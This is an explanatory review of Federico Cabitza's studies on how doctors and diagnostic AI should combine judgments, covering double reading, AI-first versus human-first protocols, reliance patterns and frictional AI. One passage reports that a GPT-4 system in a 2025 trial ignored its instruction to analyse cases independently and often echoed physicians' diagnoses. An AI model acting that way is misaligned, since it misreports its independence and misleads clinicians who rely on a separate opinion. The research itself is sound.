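# Federico Cabitza's experiments on how doctors and AI should combine their diagnoses

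## What a collaboration protocol is, and the first double-reading study (2021)

When a hospital uses artificial intelligence (AI) to help with diagnosis, a doctor usually takes part in the decision. The software labels a scan as normal or abnormal, and the doctor looks at the same scan and signs the report. Federico Cabitza, a computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca, studies how best to combine the two judgments. He and his colleagues ask clinicians to diagnose real cases, vary the rules for using the AI's opinion, and count how often the final diagnosis is right.

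Cabitza is an associate professor and, according to his university profile, consults for companies including Deloitte Italia and Siemens Healthineers Italia. In February 2026 he became head of a digital health centre at FBK, a research foundation in Trento. He discussed the appointment in FBK Magazine's *AI becoming “normal”* (2026).

Cabitza had doubts about medical AI before he ran his experiments. Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017) warned in *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, a two-page opinion article in the journal JAMA, that doctors who rely on a machine may lose skill and then do worse when the machine fails. They cited an older experiment in which 30 medical residents read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The residents' accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when the recordings carried wrong computer diagnoses.

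The article's other main example is a model that estimated the risk of death for 14,199 pneumonia patients. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than the others. Only 5.4% of them had died, against 11.3% of the others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which the model's inputs didn't include. A doctor who used the model to choose whom to send home would have sent home patients with asthma who needed intensive care. Cabitza and his co-authors concluded that hospitals and regulators should ask for proof of better patient outcomes, not just a good accuracy score.

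### Why the AI's own accuracy is not enough

Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of scans and an AI on 85%, and that their errors are independent. With the same AI, her final accuracy would be 85% if she always adopted its answer, 97% if she could tell which of them was right whenever they disagreed, and 68% if she always sided with the wrong one.

Doctors who use AI tend to do better than they would alone, but worse than the AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) found this pattern in all six clinical settings it studied, across 8,723 readings. The differences can be large. In tests of a language-model system for rare diseases, *RareLens* (2026) reports full success in 21.3% of cases for the system alone, 10.0% for physicians who used it and 0.8% for physicians without it. But in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), radiologists' accuracy rose only from 90.09% to 90.61%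 with AI help.

When the AI is wrong, its advice can do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians were right on 63% of such cases without the AI's advice and 53% with it. When the system withheld low-confidence advice, they were right on 62%, but they also missed more diagnoses. What the doctor sees, and when, is therefore worth studying separately from the AI's quality.

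### Protocols, orders and measures

A collaboration protocol is a set of rules that determine who judges a case and in what order, what the AI shows, and how the final decision is made. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) also includes in the protocol what the developers optimised the AI for and which doctors it is meant to serve.

Two protocols recur throughout Cabitza's work. In an AI-first protocol, the doctor sees the AI's advice together with the case, before making a diagnosis. In a human-first protocol, the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing any AI advice, called an unaided judgment, and may revise it after seeing the advice.

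For example, an AI might wrongly label a knee scan normal when it shows a small tear in the meniscus. Under the AI-first protocol, the radiologist sees that label when she opens the scan. She may search less carefully and report a healthy knee, and nobody can tell afterwards whether she would have found the tear alone. Under the human-first protocol, she studies the scan and records a tear before she sees the AI's label. Her report will be right if she keeps her diagnosis, but if she changes it to match the AI's label, she has shown automation bias, meaning that wrong advice from a machine led her into an error she would otherwise have avoided.

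In the opposite case, the AI is right about the tear and she would overlook it. With the AI-first protocol, she may look at the images again after seeing the label. With the human-first protocol, she has already committed to "normal" and may defend it. It is impossible to tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger.

Experimenters often study such moments with a simulated AI. They prepare advice that is right on a set share of cases and present it as the output of an AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known example by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These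 figures do not show how the same readers would have done without advice.

Three measures appear in nearly all of these studies. Accuracy is the share of all cases the reader gets right. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases the reader calls abnormal, so low sensitivity means missed disease. Specificity is the share of normal cases the reader calls normal, so low specificity means false alarms. If 20 of 100 patients are ill, a reader who calls every scan normal has 80% accuracy, 100% specificity and zero sensitivity.

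### The 2021 study and Kasparov's law

The question behind Cabitza's first large comparison of protocols came from chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, recalled a 2005 online tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won against a field that included grandmasters with strong computers, because the amateurs were better at directing their machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats both a strong machine alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. Others later named this claim Kasparov's law.

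Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, tested whether anything similar holds in radiology. They studied double reading, in which two readers judge the same image independently and a third judges it if they disagree. In their version, the third reader does not know that the first two disagreed.

The researchers recruited twelve board-certified radiologists, mainly from the Galeazzi orthopaedic institute in Milan, and had each judge 427 knee MRI scans as normal or abnormal. The scans and the correct answers came from MRNet, a Stanford collection. For every scan, the radiologists also rated their confidence and the difficulty of the case. The researchers then dropped the most accurate (86.2%) and least accurate (77.5%) radiologists as outliers. The remaining ten had a mean accuracy of 80.8%, ranging from 78.7% to 84.1%.

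The researchers trained two neural networks on the 702 scans left in the collection. The weaker network was 81.7% accurate on the 427 test scans and served as the AI member of every team. The stronger one was 84.5% accurate and represented a strong machine working alone. The paper describes it as more accurate than any of the readers, which is true only after the radiologist who scored 86.2% is removed.

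The rest of the study was computation. Each team had a first radiologist, the weaker AI as second reader, and another radiologist in reserve. Ten radiologists give 90 such ordered pairs. For each team a computer looked up the judgments already on file and applied eight different rules to them. Three of the rules show the range:

- **Majority.** If the first radiologist and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, the reserve radiologist's judgment settles the matter, two against one.
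- **Cautious.** If one of the first two is clearly more confident than the other (by at least 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the case does not look too hard (average difficulty of at most 0.70), the more confident answer stands. Otherwise the reserve radiologist joins and the majority decides. The rule needs a difficulty rating from both readers, and the paper does not explain how the neural network came by one.
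- **OR.** If the first radiologist calls the scan abnormal, that is final. If not, the AI's answer is final. One "abnormal" from either is therefore enough, and the reserve radiologist never takes part.

Two further rules use weighted majority votes, one weighting each reader's vote by accuracy and the other by confidence. The presumptuous rule takes the more confident answer and calls in the reserve only for ties. The specificity-oriented rule brings in the AI only when the first radiologist finds something abnormal, and the sensitivity-oriented rule does so only when the first radiologist finds nothing abnormal. In both, the reserve settles disagreements.

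The table gives average results in percent. Its last two columns come from a second analysis, in which the researchers built teams only from the five less accurate radiologists (79.2% on average) or only from the five more accurate ones (82.3%).

| Rule | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy, weaker readers | Accuracy, stronger readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger AI alone | 84.5 | 94.8 | 76.3 | – | – |
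| Majority | 87.7 | 83.0 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Majority, weighted by accuracy | 87.7 | 83.0 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Majority, weighted by confidence | 87.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| Cautious | 86.0 | 79.9 | 90.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 |
| Specificity-oriented | 85.1 | 76.1 | 92.3 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| Sensitivity-oriented | 83.4 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
| Presumptuous | 82.4 | 76.0 | 87.5 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
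| OR | 81.3 | 95.2 | 70.0 | 79.9 | 82.7 |

Majority voting was about three points more accurate than the stronger AI, although every member of the team was individually less accurate than that AI. Cabitza and colleagues offer this result in support of Kasparov's claim about strong machines. Voting helps because one reader's error does no harm if the other two are right. Cabitza and colleagues estimate the error rate of such a vote as roughly the cube of a single reader's, assuming independent errors, but this is too low because two wrong votes are enough to make the majority wrong. For a single-reader error rate e, the correct figure is 3e² − 2e³. When e = 0.19, this gives about 9.5%, whereas the cube gives 0.7%. The teams' actual error rate was 12.3%, which suggests that the readers and the AI often misread the same scans.

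The average majority team was more accurate than the stronger AI, but it missed many more abnormal knees while raising fewer false alarms. If the set had 191 abnormal and 236 normal scans, which fits the published rates, the stronger AI missed 10 abnormal knees and raised 56 false alarms, while the average majority team missed about 33 and raised about 20. The stronger AI alone is therefore preferable if a missed lesion is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Part of the difference may not come from teamwork, because developers can also reduce false alarms at the expense of more misses by making a network less ready to call a scan abnormal. Cabitza told FBK Magazine that in medicine "errors do not all weigh equally", and that discussing average accuracy alone does not serve clinicians.

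The AI's contribution is also unclear. The researchers tried majority votes among different numbers of their radiologists and found that most of the improvement came from going from one reader to three. They suggest that a hospital might sometimes gain more from organising its doctors well than from buying a state-of-the-art system.

The comparison of weaker and stronger readers bears on Kasparov's other claim. Weaker readers using majority voting were more accurate (87.0%) than stronger readers using the OR rule (82.7%) or the presumptuous, sensitivity-oriented or specificity-oriented rules, but not more accurate than stronger readers using the cautious rule (87.3%). When both groups used the same rule, the stronger readers were more accurate, though their advantage under majority voting (88.2% against 87.0%) was not statistically significant. So a good rule made up for about three points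 of individual skill, but only when the better readers used a less accurate rule. The OR rule had the highest sensitivity, at 95.2%. Papale, Lopiano and colleagues, in *Validating Kasparov’s Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis*, and Cabitza (2026), in *Process over Skill*, later retested the law with sixteen radiologists.

Better rules also need more readings. Among the stronger readers' teams, majority voting took about 2.3 readings per scan, one of them by the AI, against about 1.6 for the OR rule. Cabitza and colleagues recommend the cautious rule because they consider it almost as accurate as majority voting and much more efficient, but by their own figures it took about 2.2 readings per scan, only slightly fewer than majority voting.

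Whether the result holds for other AIs depends on how strong they are. The network in these teams was about as good as the radiologists, and voting works best among near-equals. If errors are independent, adding the votes of two radiologists who are each 81% accurate makes the result worse once the AI's own accuracy passes about 95%, because they outvote it too often when it is right. In chess, too, people have come to add less to strong software since 2005. Edwards wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) just after winning the world title in correspondence chess, which permits computer help. He reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win because every player has access to much the same powerful software.

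The paper's very small p-values deserve less trust than its averages, because they overstate how surely the result would hold for other radiologists. Cabitza and colleagues tested the 90 teams against the stronger AI as if they were 90 separate observations, but the same ten radiologists make up all of them. Under majority voting it makes no difference which radiologist reads first, so the 90 teams produce only 45 distinct sets of decisions. Under the OR rule the reserve never votes, so there are only ten. As the researchers acknowledge, double reading is also unusual for knee MRI. It is normally used in screening programmes for diseases such as breast cancer.

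The study's largest limitation is that no radiologist saw advice from the AI or a colleague. Cabitza and colleagues kept the readings independent to avoid automation bias, and simulated the teams by computer afterwards. The percentages therefore describe the results of voting on judgments that people made alone. They don't measure how doctors react to seeing an AI's opinion, which Cabitza's group studied in its 2023 comparison of AI-first and human-first protocols.

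## The 2023 experiments: AI advice before or after the doctor's own judgment

The radiologists in the 2021 study never saw the AI's answers. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza and colleagues showed clinicians an AI's advice either before they made their own judgment (AI-first, the "rams" of the title) or after (human-first, the "hounds"). A "white box" is an AI system that gives reasons for its output. The researchers ran two experiments, one with knee MRI scans and one with ECGs, and concluded that doctors diagnose more accurately when the advice comes first. The ECG experiment supports that conclusion, but the MRI experiment gives it very little support, as figures from a 2026 reanalysis show.

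### How the two experiments worked

In the MRI experiment, twelve board-certified radiologists each judged 240 knee scans from MRNet, the same Stanford collection as in 2021. Eight of them were subspecialists, whom the researchers classed as more expert. The advice came from a simulated AI that was right on 80% of the scans. Each radiologist judged 120 scans AI-first, with the AI's answer on the same page as the images, and the other 120 human-first. In each half, 60 scans also came with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output.

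The ECG experiment took place at the University Hospital of Siena with 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists. They read 20 ECGs, which a cardiologist had chosen to balance easy and hard cases. The simulated AI diagnosed 70% of them correctly. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers randomly divided the readers into a human-first group of 21 and an AI-first group of 23. Human-first readers wrote a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and could revise their own, then read a short written explanation and gave a final answer. AI-first readers saw the AI's diagnosis with the ECG, wrote their own, then read the explanation and could revise.

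The researchers told the readers that the AI had generated these explanations, but a cardiologist had written them and had made 40% of them wrong or irrelevant. The flawed explanations were in the cases where readers most needed help, four of the nine medium cases and four of the six difficult ones, while none of the five simple cases had one. In the first five cases, both the advice and the explanation were correct, so that readers would not start out distrusting the system.

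### Accuracy by order and explanation

The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses. "Explained" means the AI's advice came with a heat map in the MRI experiment and a written explanation in the ECG experiment.

| Readers | AI alone | Unaided | Human-first | Human-first, explained | AI-first | AI-first, explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRI, lower expertise | 80 | 77 | 84 | 73 | 81 | 83 |
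| MRI, higher expertise | 80 | 81 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 86 |
| ECG, novices | 70 | 45 | 63 | 67 | 83 | 82 |
| ECG, experts | 70 | 66 | 68 | 69 | 82 | 82 |

AI-first was significantly more accurate than human-first in both experiments (p = .033 for MRI, p below .001 for ECGs). Chance differences in readers' scores would rarely produce gaps that large. Explanations made no significant difference in either experiment (p = .095 and .081). The AI-first readers also did better than both the AI alone and the unaided readers, a synergy that experiments on doctors with AI seldom find.

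### The knee MRI gap comes from one condition

In the MRI experiment, the twelve radiologists averaged about 84% accuracy with AI-first and 81% with human-first. All of that gap comes from the scans with heat maps, where the figures were 85% and 78%. On the scans without heat maps, human-first was one point ahead (85% against 84%). Cabitza and colleagues compared the four conditions pair by pair, but with so few readers, none of the differences was statistically significant.

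They blame the heat maps for the low accuracy in the human-first condition that included them. But each condition used a different set of 60 scans, and some sets may have been harder than others. The significance tests compared readers' scores, so they don't account for differences in difficulty between the sets.

For the human-first scans it is possible to check, because the radiologists diagnosed all 120 of them before seeing any advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reanalysed these diagnoses. They report how many the radiologists changed after the advice, and how far the changes for the better outnumbered those for the worse. For example, the lower-expertise radiologists changed 8% of their diagnoses on the heat-map scans, and the surplus of good changes over bad ones was 14% of all changes. That is a net gain of about one percentage point (0.08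 × 0.14). Since they ended at 73%, they must have been right on about 72% of these scans before they saw the advice or the heat map. The same calculation for each group gives the following percentages:

| Human-first MRI readers | Final accuracy | Net gain from changes | Implied accuracy before advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower expertise, plain advice | 84 | 2.3 | 82 |
| Lower expertise, heat map | 73 | 1.1 | 72 |
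| Higher expertise, plain advice | 85 | 0.4 | 85 |
| Higher expertise, heat map | 80 | 0.7 | 79 |

The implied starting points average 77% for lower expertise and 82% for higher expertise, which is consistent with the 77% and 81% in the 2023 paper. The radiologists were already six to ten points less accurate on the heat-map scans before any heat map appeared, so the heat maps can't have caused that gap. The most likely reason is that those scans were harder.

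The apparent advantage of AI-first for knee scans depends on the same condition, so it too probably reflects which scans were in each group. Nobody diagnosed the AI-first scans unaided, so we don't know whether they were easy or hard.

### The ECG gap is large, but between two groups

Both ECG groups read the same 20 cases, so a difference in difficulty can't explain that result. The gap is also much wider. With plain advice, novices scored 83% in the AI-first group and 63% in the human-first group, while experts scored 82% and 68%. The human-first novices would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 70% of the time.

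The weakness of this comparison is that the two groups contained different readers, and the AI-first group never gave unaided diagnoses. If the AI-first readers happened to be better, their skill would explain part of the gap. Random allocation makes a very large imbalance unlikely, and the researchers describe the groups as equivalent in expertise, but some imbalance is normal with groups of 21 and 23 readers.

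The AI-first score is also surprisingly high. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 ECGs, so accepting all of its correct advice would give a reader 70%. The novices' other 13 percentage points must have come from the six ECGs with wrong advice. So they were right on at least 43% of those six while rejecting almost none of the correct advice. Novices in the other group, working without advice, were right on only 45% of all cases. The inexperienced mammogram readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did far worse when the suggestion was wrong.

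Perhaps the wrong advice in Siena was easy to spot. There were only six such cases, and a different six might have given a much lower score. In the companion paper, Cabitza and colleagues name the small number of cases as a limitation. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in how far readers trusted such systems at the end (adjusted p = .787), even though the groups' accuracy differed greatly.

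I would give this experiment more weight than the MRI one, but it is one set of 20 ECGs at one hospital.

### Eight reliance patterns

Cabitza and colleagues sort cases by whether the doctor's unaided judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right or wrong, because accuracy alone doesn't show how a doctor used the advice. They call the eight combinations reliance patterns.

| Unaided judgment | AI advice | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Related bias or effect |
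| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | automation complacency |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | extreme algorithmic aversion |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | conservatism bias |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | algorithm appreciation |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | automation bias |
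| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | algorithmic aversion |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | extreme algorithmic aversion |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | confirmation bias in later cases |

"Over-reliance" here means dropping one's own first judgment in favor of the AI's advice, whether or not that advice is right. It is beneficial when the advice is right.

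A radiologist shows automation bias when she correctly diagnoses a meniscus tear but drops the diagnosis because the AI classifies the knee as normal (right, wrong, wrong in the table). The opposite error is conservatism bias, in which she sticks with her wrong diagnosis of "normal" although the AI correctly detects a tear (wrong, right, wrong).

Under AI-first, only the advice and the final decision are recorded, so the researchers could analyse these reliance patterns only for human-first. They recommend AI-first as a way to avoid the biases that human-first can trigger, but they had no measure of automation bias under AI-first. The high ECG scores limit how much harm wrong advice can have done there, but they don't show how often it led a reader away from a correct diagnosis.

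Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of how much its advice influenced doctors. In the human-first half of the MRI experiment, Campagner and colleagues found that the final diagnosis matched the AI's 71% of the time, but the radiologists had changed only 6% of their diagnoses after seeing the advice, so the advice did not cause most of the agreement.

The same reanalysis reports both errors as odds ratios, where 1 means that readers made the error about as often as they avoided it. The radiologists scored 6.94 for conservatism bias, which the 2026 paper renames self-anchoring, so when the advice was correct and their own diagnosis was wrong, they kept their diagnosis far more often than they changed it. They scored 0.02 for automation bias. Subgroup scores for automation bias, split by expertise and heat map, range from 0.06 to 0.22, which doesn't fit an overall score of 0.02, but all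 of them are far below 1. At least for these radiologists, the main problem with human-first was that they ignored good advice.

### How many changes were for the worse

Cabitza and colleagues report that the AI's advice changed about 1 in 20 diagnoses in the MRI experiment and 3 in 20 in the ECG experiment, and that just under half of the changes in each experiment were for the worse. They say this challenges the common assumption that a person with a computer does better than the person alone.

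For the MRI experiment, the reanalysis roughly matches the "just under half" figure, with about 41% of changes for the worse. For the ECG experiment it gives about 15%, and the accuracy figures support this lower number. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues report in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025) that the human-first ECG readers were 54% accurate before advice and 66% at the end, a gain of 12 points. If readers changed 15% of their diagnoses, accuracy could have risen by only a point or two if nearly half of those changes were mistakes, but would have risen by about ten points if 15% were. So "just under half" seems to hold only for the knee scans.

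### The white-box paradox

Cabitza's group calls it the white-box paradox when adding an explanation to AI advice leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it. The 2023 paper's most striking evidence is the low accuracy of doctors who made their own judgment before seeing AI advice with heat maps, but most of that shortfall was present before they saw the heat maps. The remaining evidence is closer to no effect than to a drop in accuracy. Lower-expertise radiologists gained about one point from advice with a heat map and two from plain advice, and the difference was even smaller for the higher-expertise group.

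The reliance patterns show some sign of harm from heat maps. In the MRI experiment, Cabitza and colleagues found that human-first readers gave in to wrong advice significantly more often when it came with a heat map. The scores in the reanalysis show the same pattern (0.22 with heat maps and 0.10 without, for lower expertise), but their margins of error overlap.

The ECG experiment is a weak test of explanations, because every reader saw the explanation last. The human-first novices' rise from 63% to 67% may have come as much from seeing the case a third time as from reading the explanation. In the companion paper, Cabitza and colleagues report that readers did not rate correct explanations significantly higher than wrong ones. Readers who rated the explanations highly also changed their diagnoses more often (a correlation of 0.57). These results suggest that an explanation can persuade a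 doctor who can't reliably tell that it is wrong.

Later work suggests that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on whether it is correct. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations Considered Harmful*, found that misleading explanations led people into errors even when the advice itself was right. In a chest X-ray study by another group, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), explanations improved performance when they and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. They did harm when only one of the two was right. For example, a correct explanation attached to a wrong answer made users more likely to accept that answer.

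*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations also failed as a safeguard. A biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. But *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites experiments in which explanations made clinicians using AI more accurate, and others in which they reduced over-reliance. The paradox is best read as a warning that explanations can fail, since the 2023 experiments don't show that they usually do.

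### Why order might matter, and why the researchers still recommend human-first

The result surprised Cabitza and colleagues, because earlier experiments with laypeople had led them to expect that advice shown at the start would bias the reader. They suggest that clinicians may differ from laypeople because clinicians know their task and are used to computer aids, such as the automatic readings that ECG machines commonly print.

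They offer two conjectures about the cause. One is anchoring, the tendency of a doctor who has written down a diagnosis to defend it, even against correct advice. The radiologists' self-anchoring score fits this well, but the ECG novices' results fit it badly. With plain advice the novices scored 0.51, meaning they accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it, yet they had the largest gap between the two orders. Anchoring is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

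The other conjecture is based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Under human-first, the doctor may commit to a gut reaction, and the AI's later advice may not be enough to make her rethink the case. Under AI-first, the AI's answer may replace her gut reaction and leave her free to examine that answer slowly. Neither experiment tested this idea.

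The researchers call both studies exploratory. Both had too few readers to compare levels of expertise reliably, and the readers knew that a wrong answer would not harm any patient.

Although AI-first was more accurate, Cabitza and colleagues write that human-first protocols "should still be encouraged". They recommend using these protocols at least when a hospital starts to use an AI system, and again at regular, short intervals. Each period produces a record of how well the doctors diagnose on their own. The hospital can then see whether their skills are declining, how often the AI's advice changes a diagnosis, and whether those changes are improvements.

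Going by the ECG figures for plain advice, this monitoring would lower accuracy by 14 to 20 points for as long as each period lasts. Going by the knee MRI figures for plain advice, it would not lower accuracy at all. But a human-first period measures only how doctors treat advice after they have committed to an answer. If the hospital then goes back to AI-first, it will know how good its doctors are without the AI, but not how often they follow the AI's wrong advice.

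## Making doctors decide first: other groups' tests and Cabitza's later designs (2022 to 2026)

Three experiments by other groups also compared AI-first with human-first and found much smaller differences than the 14 to 20 points in Siena. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested veterinary radiologists on X-rays of dogs. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used cases of rare hormone disorders and an AI that searched the medical literature before answering.

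The table gives percentages of correct diagnoses, or for the trial, average scores in percent.

| Experiment | Doctors | AI alone | Unaided | Human-first | AI-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | 94 | – | 90 | 91 |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | 87 | 75 | 82 | 85 |
| Huang and colleagues | junior specialists | 57 | 35 | 48–56 | 45–60 |

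The one-point and three-point gaps are not statistically significant. The last row gives the range across individual doctors, and the two ranges overlap almost completely.

### What the radiologists did with the AI's flags

The veterinary experiment is the closest of the three to Cabitza's knee MRI experiment. For each of 40 X-rays, the radiologists decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI flagged the findings it rated as present. Eleven radiologists worked AI-first and eight human-first. Accuracy is a crude measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who ticked nothing would have scored 93%, more than either group did.

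When the AI flagged a finding, AI-first readers marked it as present 71% of the time and human-first readers 65%. The human-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the flags, and they kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. Cabitza's knee radiologists also tended to keep their first diagnoses.

Fogliato and colleagues also measured how AI-first readers do when the advice is wrong, which the 2023 experiments couldn't. On findings that experts usually agree about, AI-first readers were two points more accurate than human-first readers when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and four points less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). At those rates, AI-first readers would be more accurate overall if the AI were right more than about two-thirds of the time. The estimates are too imprecise to rely on that threshold, and readers might treat a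 weaker AI differently, but the results suggest that the better order depends on how good the AI is.

So this experiment supports Cabitza's anchoring explanation more than it supports the size of his effect.

### When the doctor's answer influences the AI

The physicians in the 2025 trial had an hour to work through up to six cases. Graders scored their diagnoses, the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed. In the human-first group, the physicians answered alone, then pasted the case and their answers into a customised version of GPT-4. The model gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs and invited discussion.

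AI-first scored 3.0 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. This interval is compatible with no difference or a modest advantage for AI-first, but not with a gap as large as the one in Siena. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI-first was 8.9 points better (p = .026). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the same p-value would be from a single planned test.

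The trial also revealed a problem with human-first that Cabitza's experiments couldn't have shown, because he fixed the advice in advance. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it didn't follow them. In 48% of the human-first cases that Everett and colleagues sampled, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI had seen only the case. The physician's answers had therefore influenced some of these second opinions. Developers could prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

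### When doctors do change their minds

The 2026 comparison provides little evidence about which order is more accurate. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 cases alone and then again after reading the AI's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. Because the two groups were made up of different doctors, differences in skill could hide an effect of order or be mistaken for one.

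The results on agreement conflict with the veterinary ones. The human-first specialists and the AI were both right or both wrong in 85% to 94% of cases, compared with 63% to 88% for the AI-first doctors. The human-first specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses after reading the AI's output.

A likely reason is the difficulty of the cases. Junior specialists working alone were right on about a third of them and the AI was right on more than half, so the juniors had good reason to defer to it. The veterinary radiologists were doing familiar work and were nearly as good at it as the AI. If this explanation is right, stubbornness should be less of a problem for human-first designs when doctors know they are struggling.

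Based on the three experiments, I think that having doctors decide first usually lowers accuracy by a few points at most, and that the Siena gap is an outlier.

### Why Cabitza kept building human-first systems

Cabitza accepts some loss of ease, and perhaps of accuracy, to keep doctors attentive and preserve their skills. In *Never tell me the odds* (2024), Cabitza, Natali and colleagues call this approach frictional AI, meaning decision support designed to make users think before accepting advice. A frictional system might offer several candidate answers or decline to answer hard cases. It might also argue for opposing diagnoses, show similar past cases, or, as in human-first designs, stay silent until the doctor has answered.

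The argument starts from the conjecture in Cabitza's 2017 article that relying on a machine erodes doctors' skills. Cabitza and colleagues concede that it is "still in need of strong empirical confirmation", but argue that, as a precaution, designers should treat it as true until someone disproves it. Chiara Natali, who wrote her doctoral thesis under Cabitza, describes the drawback of this approach in *Frictional AI* (2024) as "a slight cost in efficiency and comfort".

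But precaution applies to today's patients too. If having doctors decide first lowers accuracy by three percentage points, three more patients in every hundred get a wrong diagnosis now, to prevent a loss of skill that nobody has measured. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much skill the friction preserves. Cabitza's next experiments measured whether frictional systems help doctors on the spot, not whether they preserve skill.

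### Similar cases instead of a verdict

In the 2024 experiment, ten spine specialists and six orthopaedic residents looked for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays. For each X-ray, the procedure had three steps:

1. The doctor recorded whether there was a fracture, how hard the case was and how confident he or she felt.
2. The system showed three similar past X-rays with known diagnoses. Two of them had the diagnosis the doctor had just given and one had the opposite diagnosis. The system gave no verdict and no probability.
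3. The doctor recorded a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The doctors changed 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. They kept 50 of their 61 wrong diagnoses, which may partly be because two of the three examples always supported the doctor's first answer.

The residents did not benefit. The published rates imply that the specialists made ten good changes and two bad ones, while the residents made one good change and three bad ones. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the residents may have been fixated on their first answers. But the residents also started out more accurate (83% against 76%), so they had less room to improve. The residents still rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did.

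The paper's estimate that the system prevented one specialist error in every six diagnoses is far too high. It comes from a formula applied to a standardised effect size. By the counts above, specialists made eight fewer errors in 180 diagnoses, or about one fewer in every 22.

The doctors' confidence changed more than their accuracy. It stayed the same in about half of the readings, and where it changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell (p = .0014). Cabitza and his co-authors treat this as a benefit, but it is one only if confidence rose more on correct diagnoses than on wrong ones, and most of the wrong diagnoses went uncorrected.

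### A system that argues both sides

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) had the AI present the evidence for each diagnosis and left the doctor to judge between them. They call this design "judicial", in contrast to an "oracular" system, which gives a verdict.

Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists first diagnosed 18 difficult spine X-rays alone. They then saw two heat maps of each X-ray, one supporting a fracture and one supporting its absence, and gave a final diagnosis. A doctor can't copy such a system, because it doesn't indicate which map is correct.

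Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = .045). The abstract reports "an overall accuracy increase of 0.24" without giving a unit. If that means 24 percentage points, the increase is more than ten times the gain from similar cases, and I would want to see it repeated before believing it. Confidence also rose, particularly on complex cases (p = .034). Less experienced doctors benefited less, and Cabitza and colleagues suspect that weighing two opposing maps overloaded them.

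Both p-values are close to the usual .05 threshold, and the accuracy result holds for one subgroup on one kind of case, so the results could plausibly be due to chance. Some of the improvement may also come from looking at each X-ray twice, because neither this experiment nor the one with similar cases had a group that took a second look without help.

The weaker results for less experienced doctors are a problem for frictional AI, since trainees have the most left to learn. In the hormone-disorder cases, by contrast, residents who had the AI's answer from the start were right 49% to 62% of the time, while other residents working alone averaged 23%. Friction might still teach trainees more in the long run, but so far they have gained less from it in the short term.

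Making doctors doubt the AI is not enough either. Cabitza's group had tried this in *Let me think!* (2023), an AI-first experiment with 16 orthopaedists. After the AI's verdict, the doctors saw two similar X-rays, one the AI had classified correctly and one it had got wrong. They changed about 4% of their diagnoses, more often for the worse than for the better. The more experienced doctors made a disproportionate share of the bad changes, yet they rated these X-rays more useful than their less experienced colleagues did.

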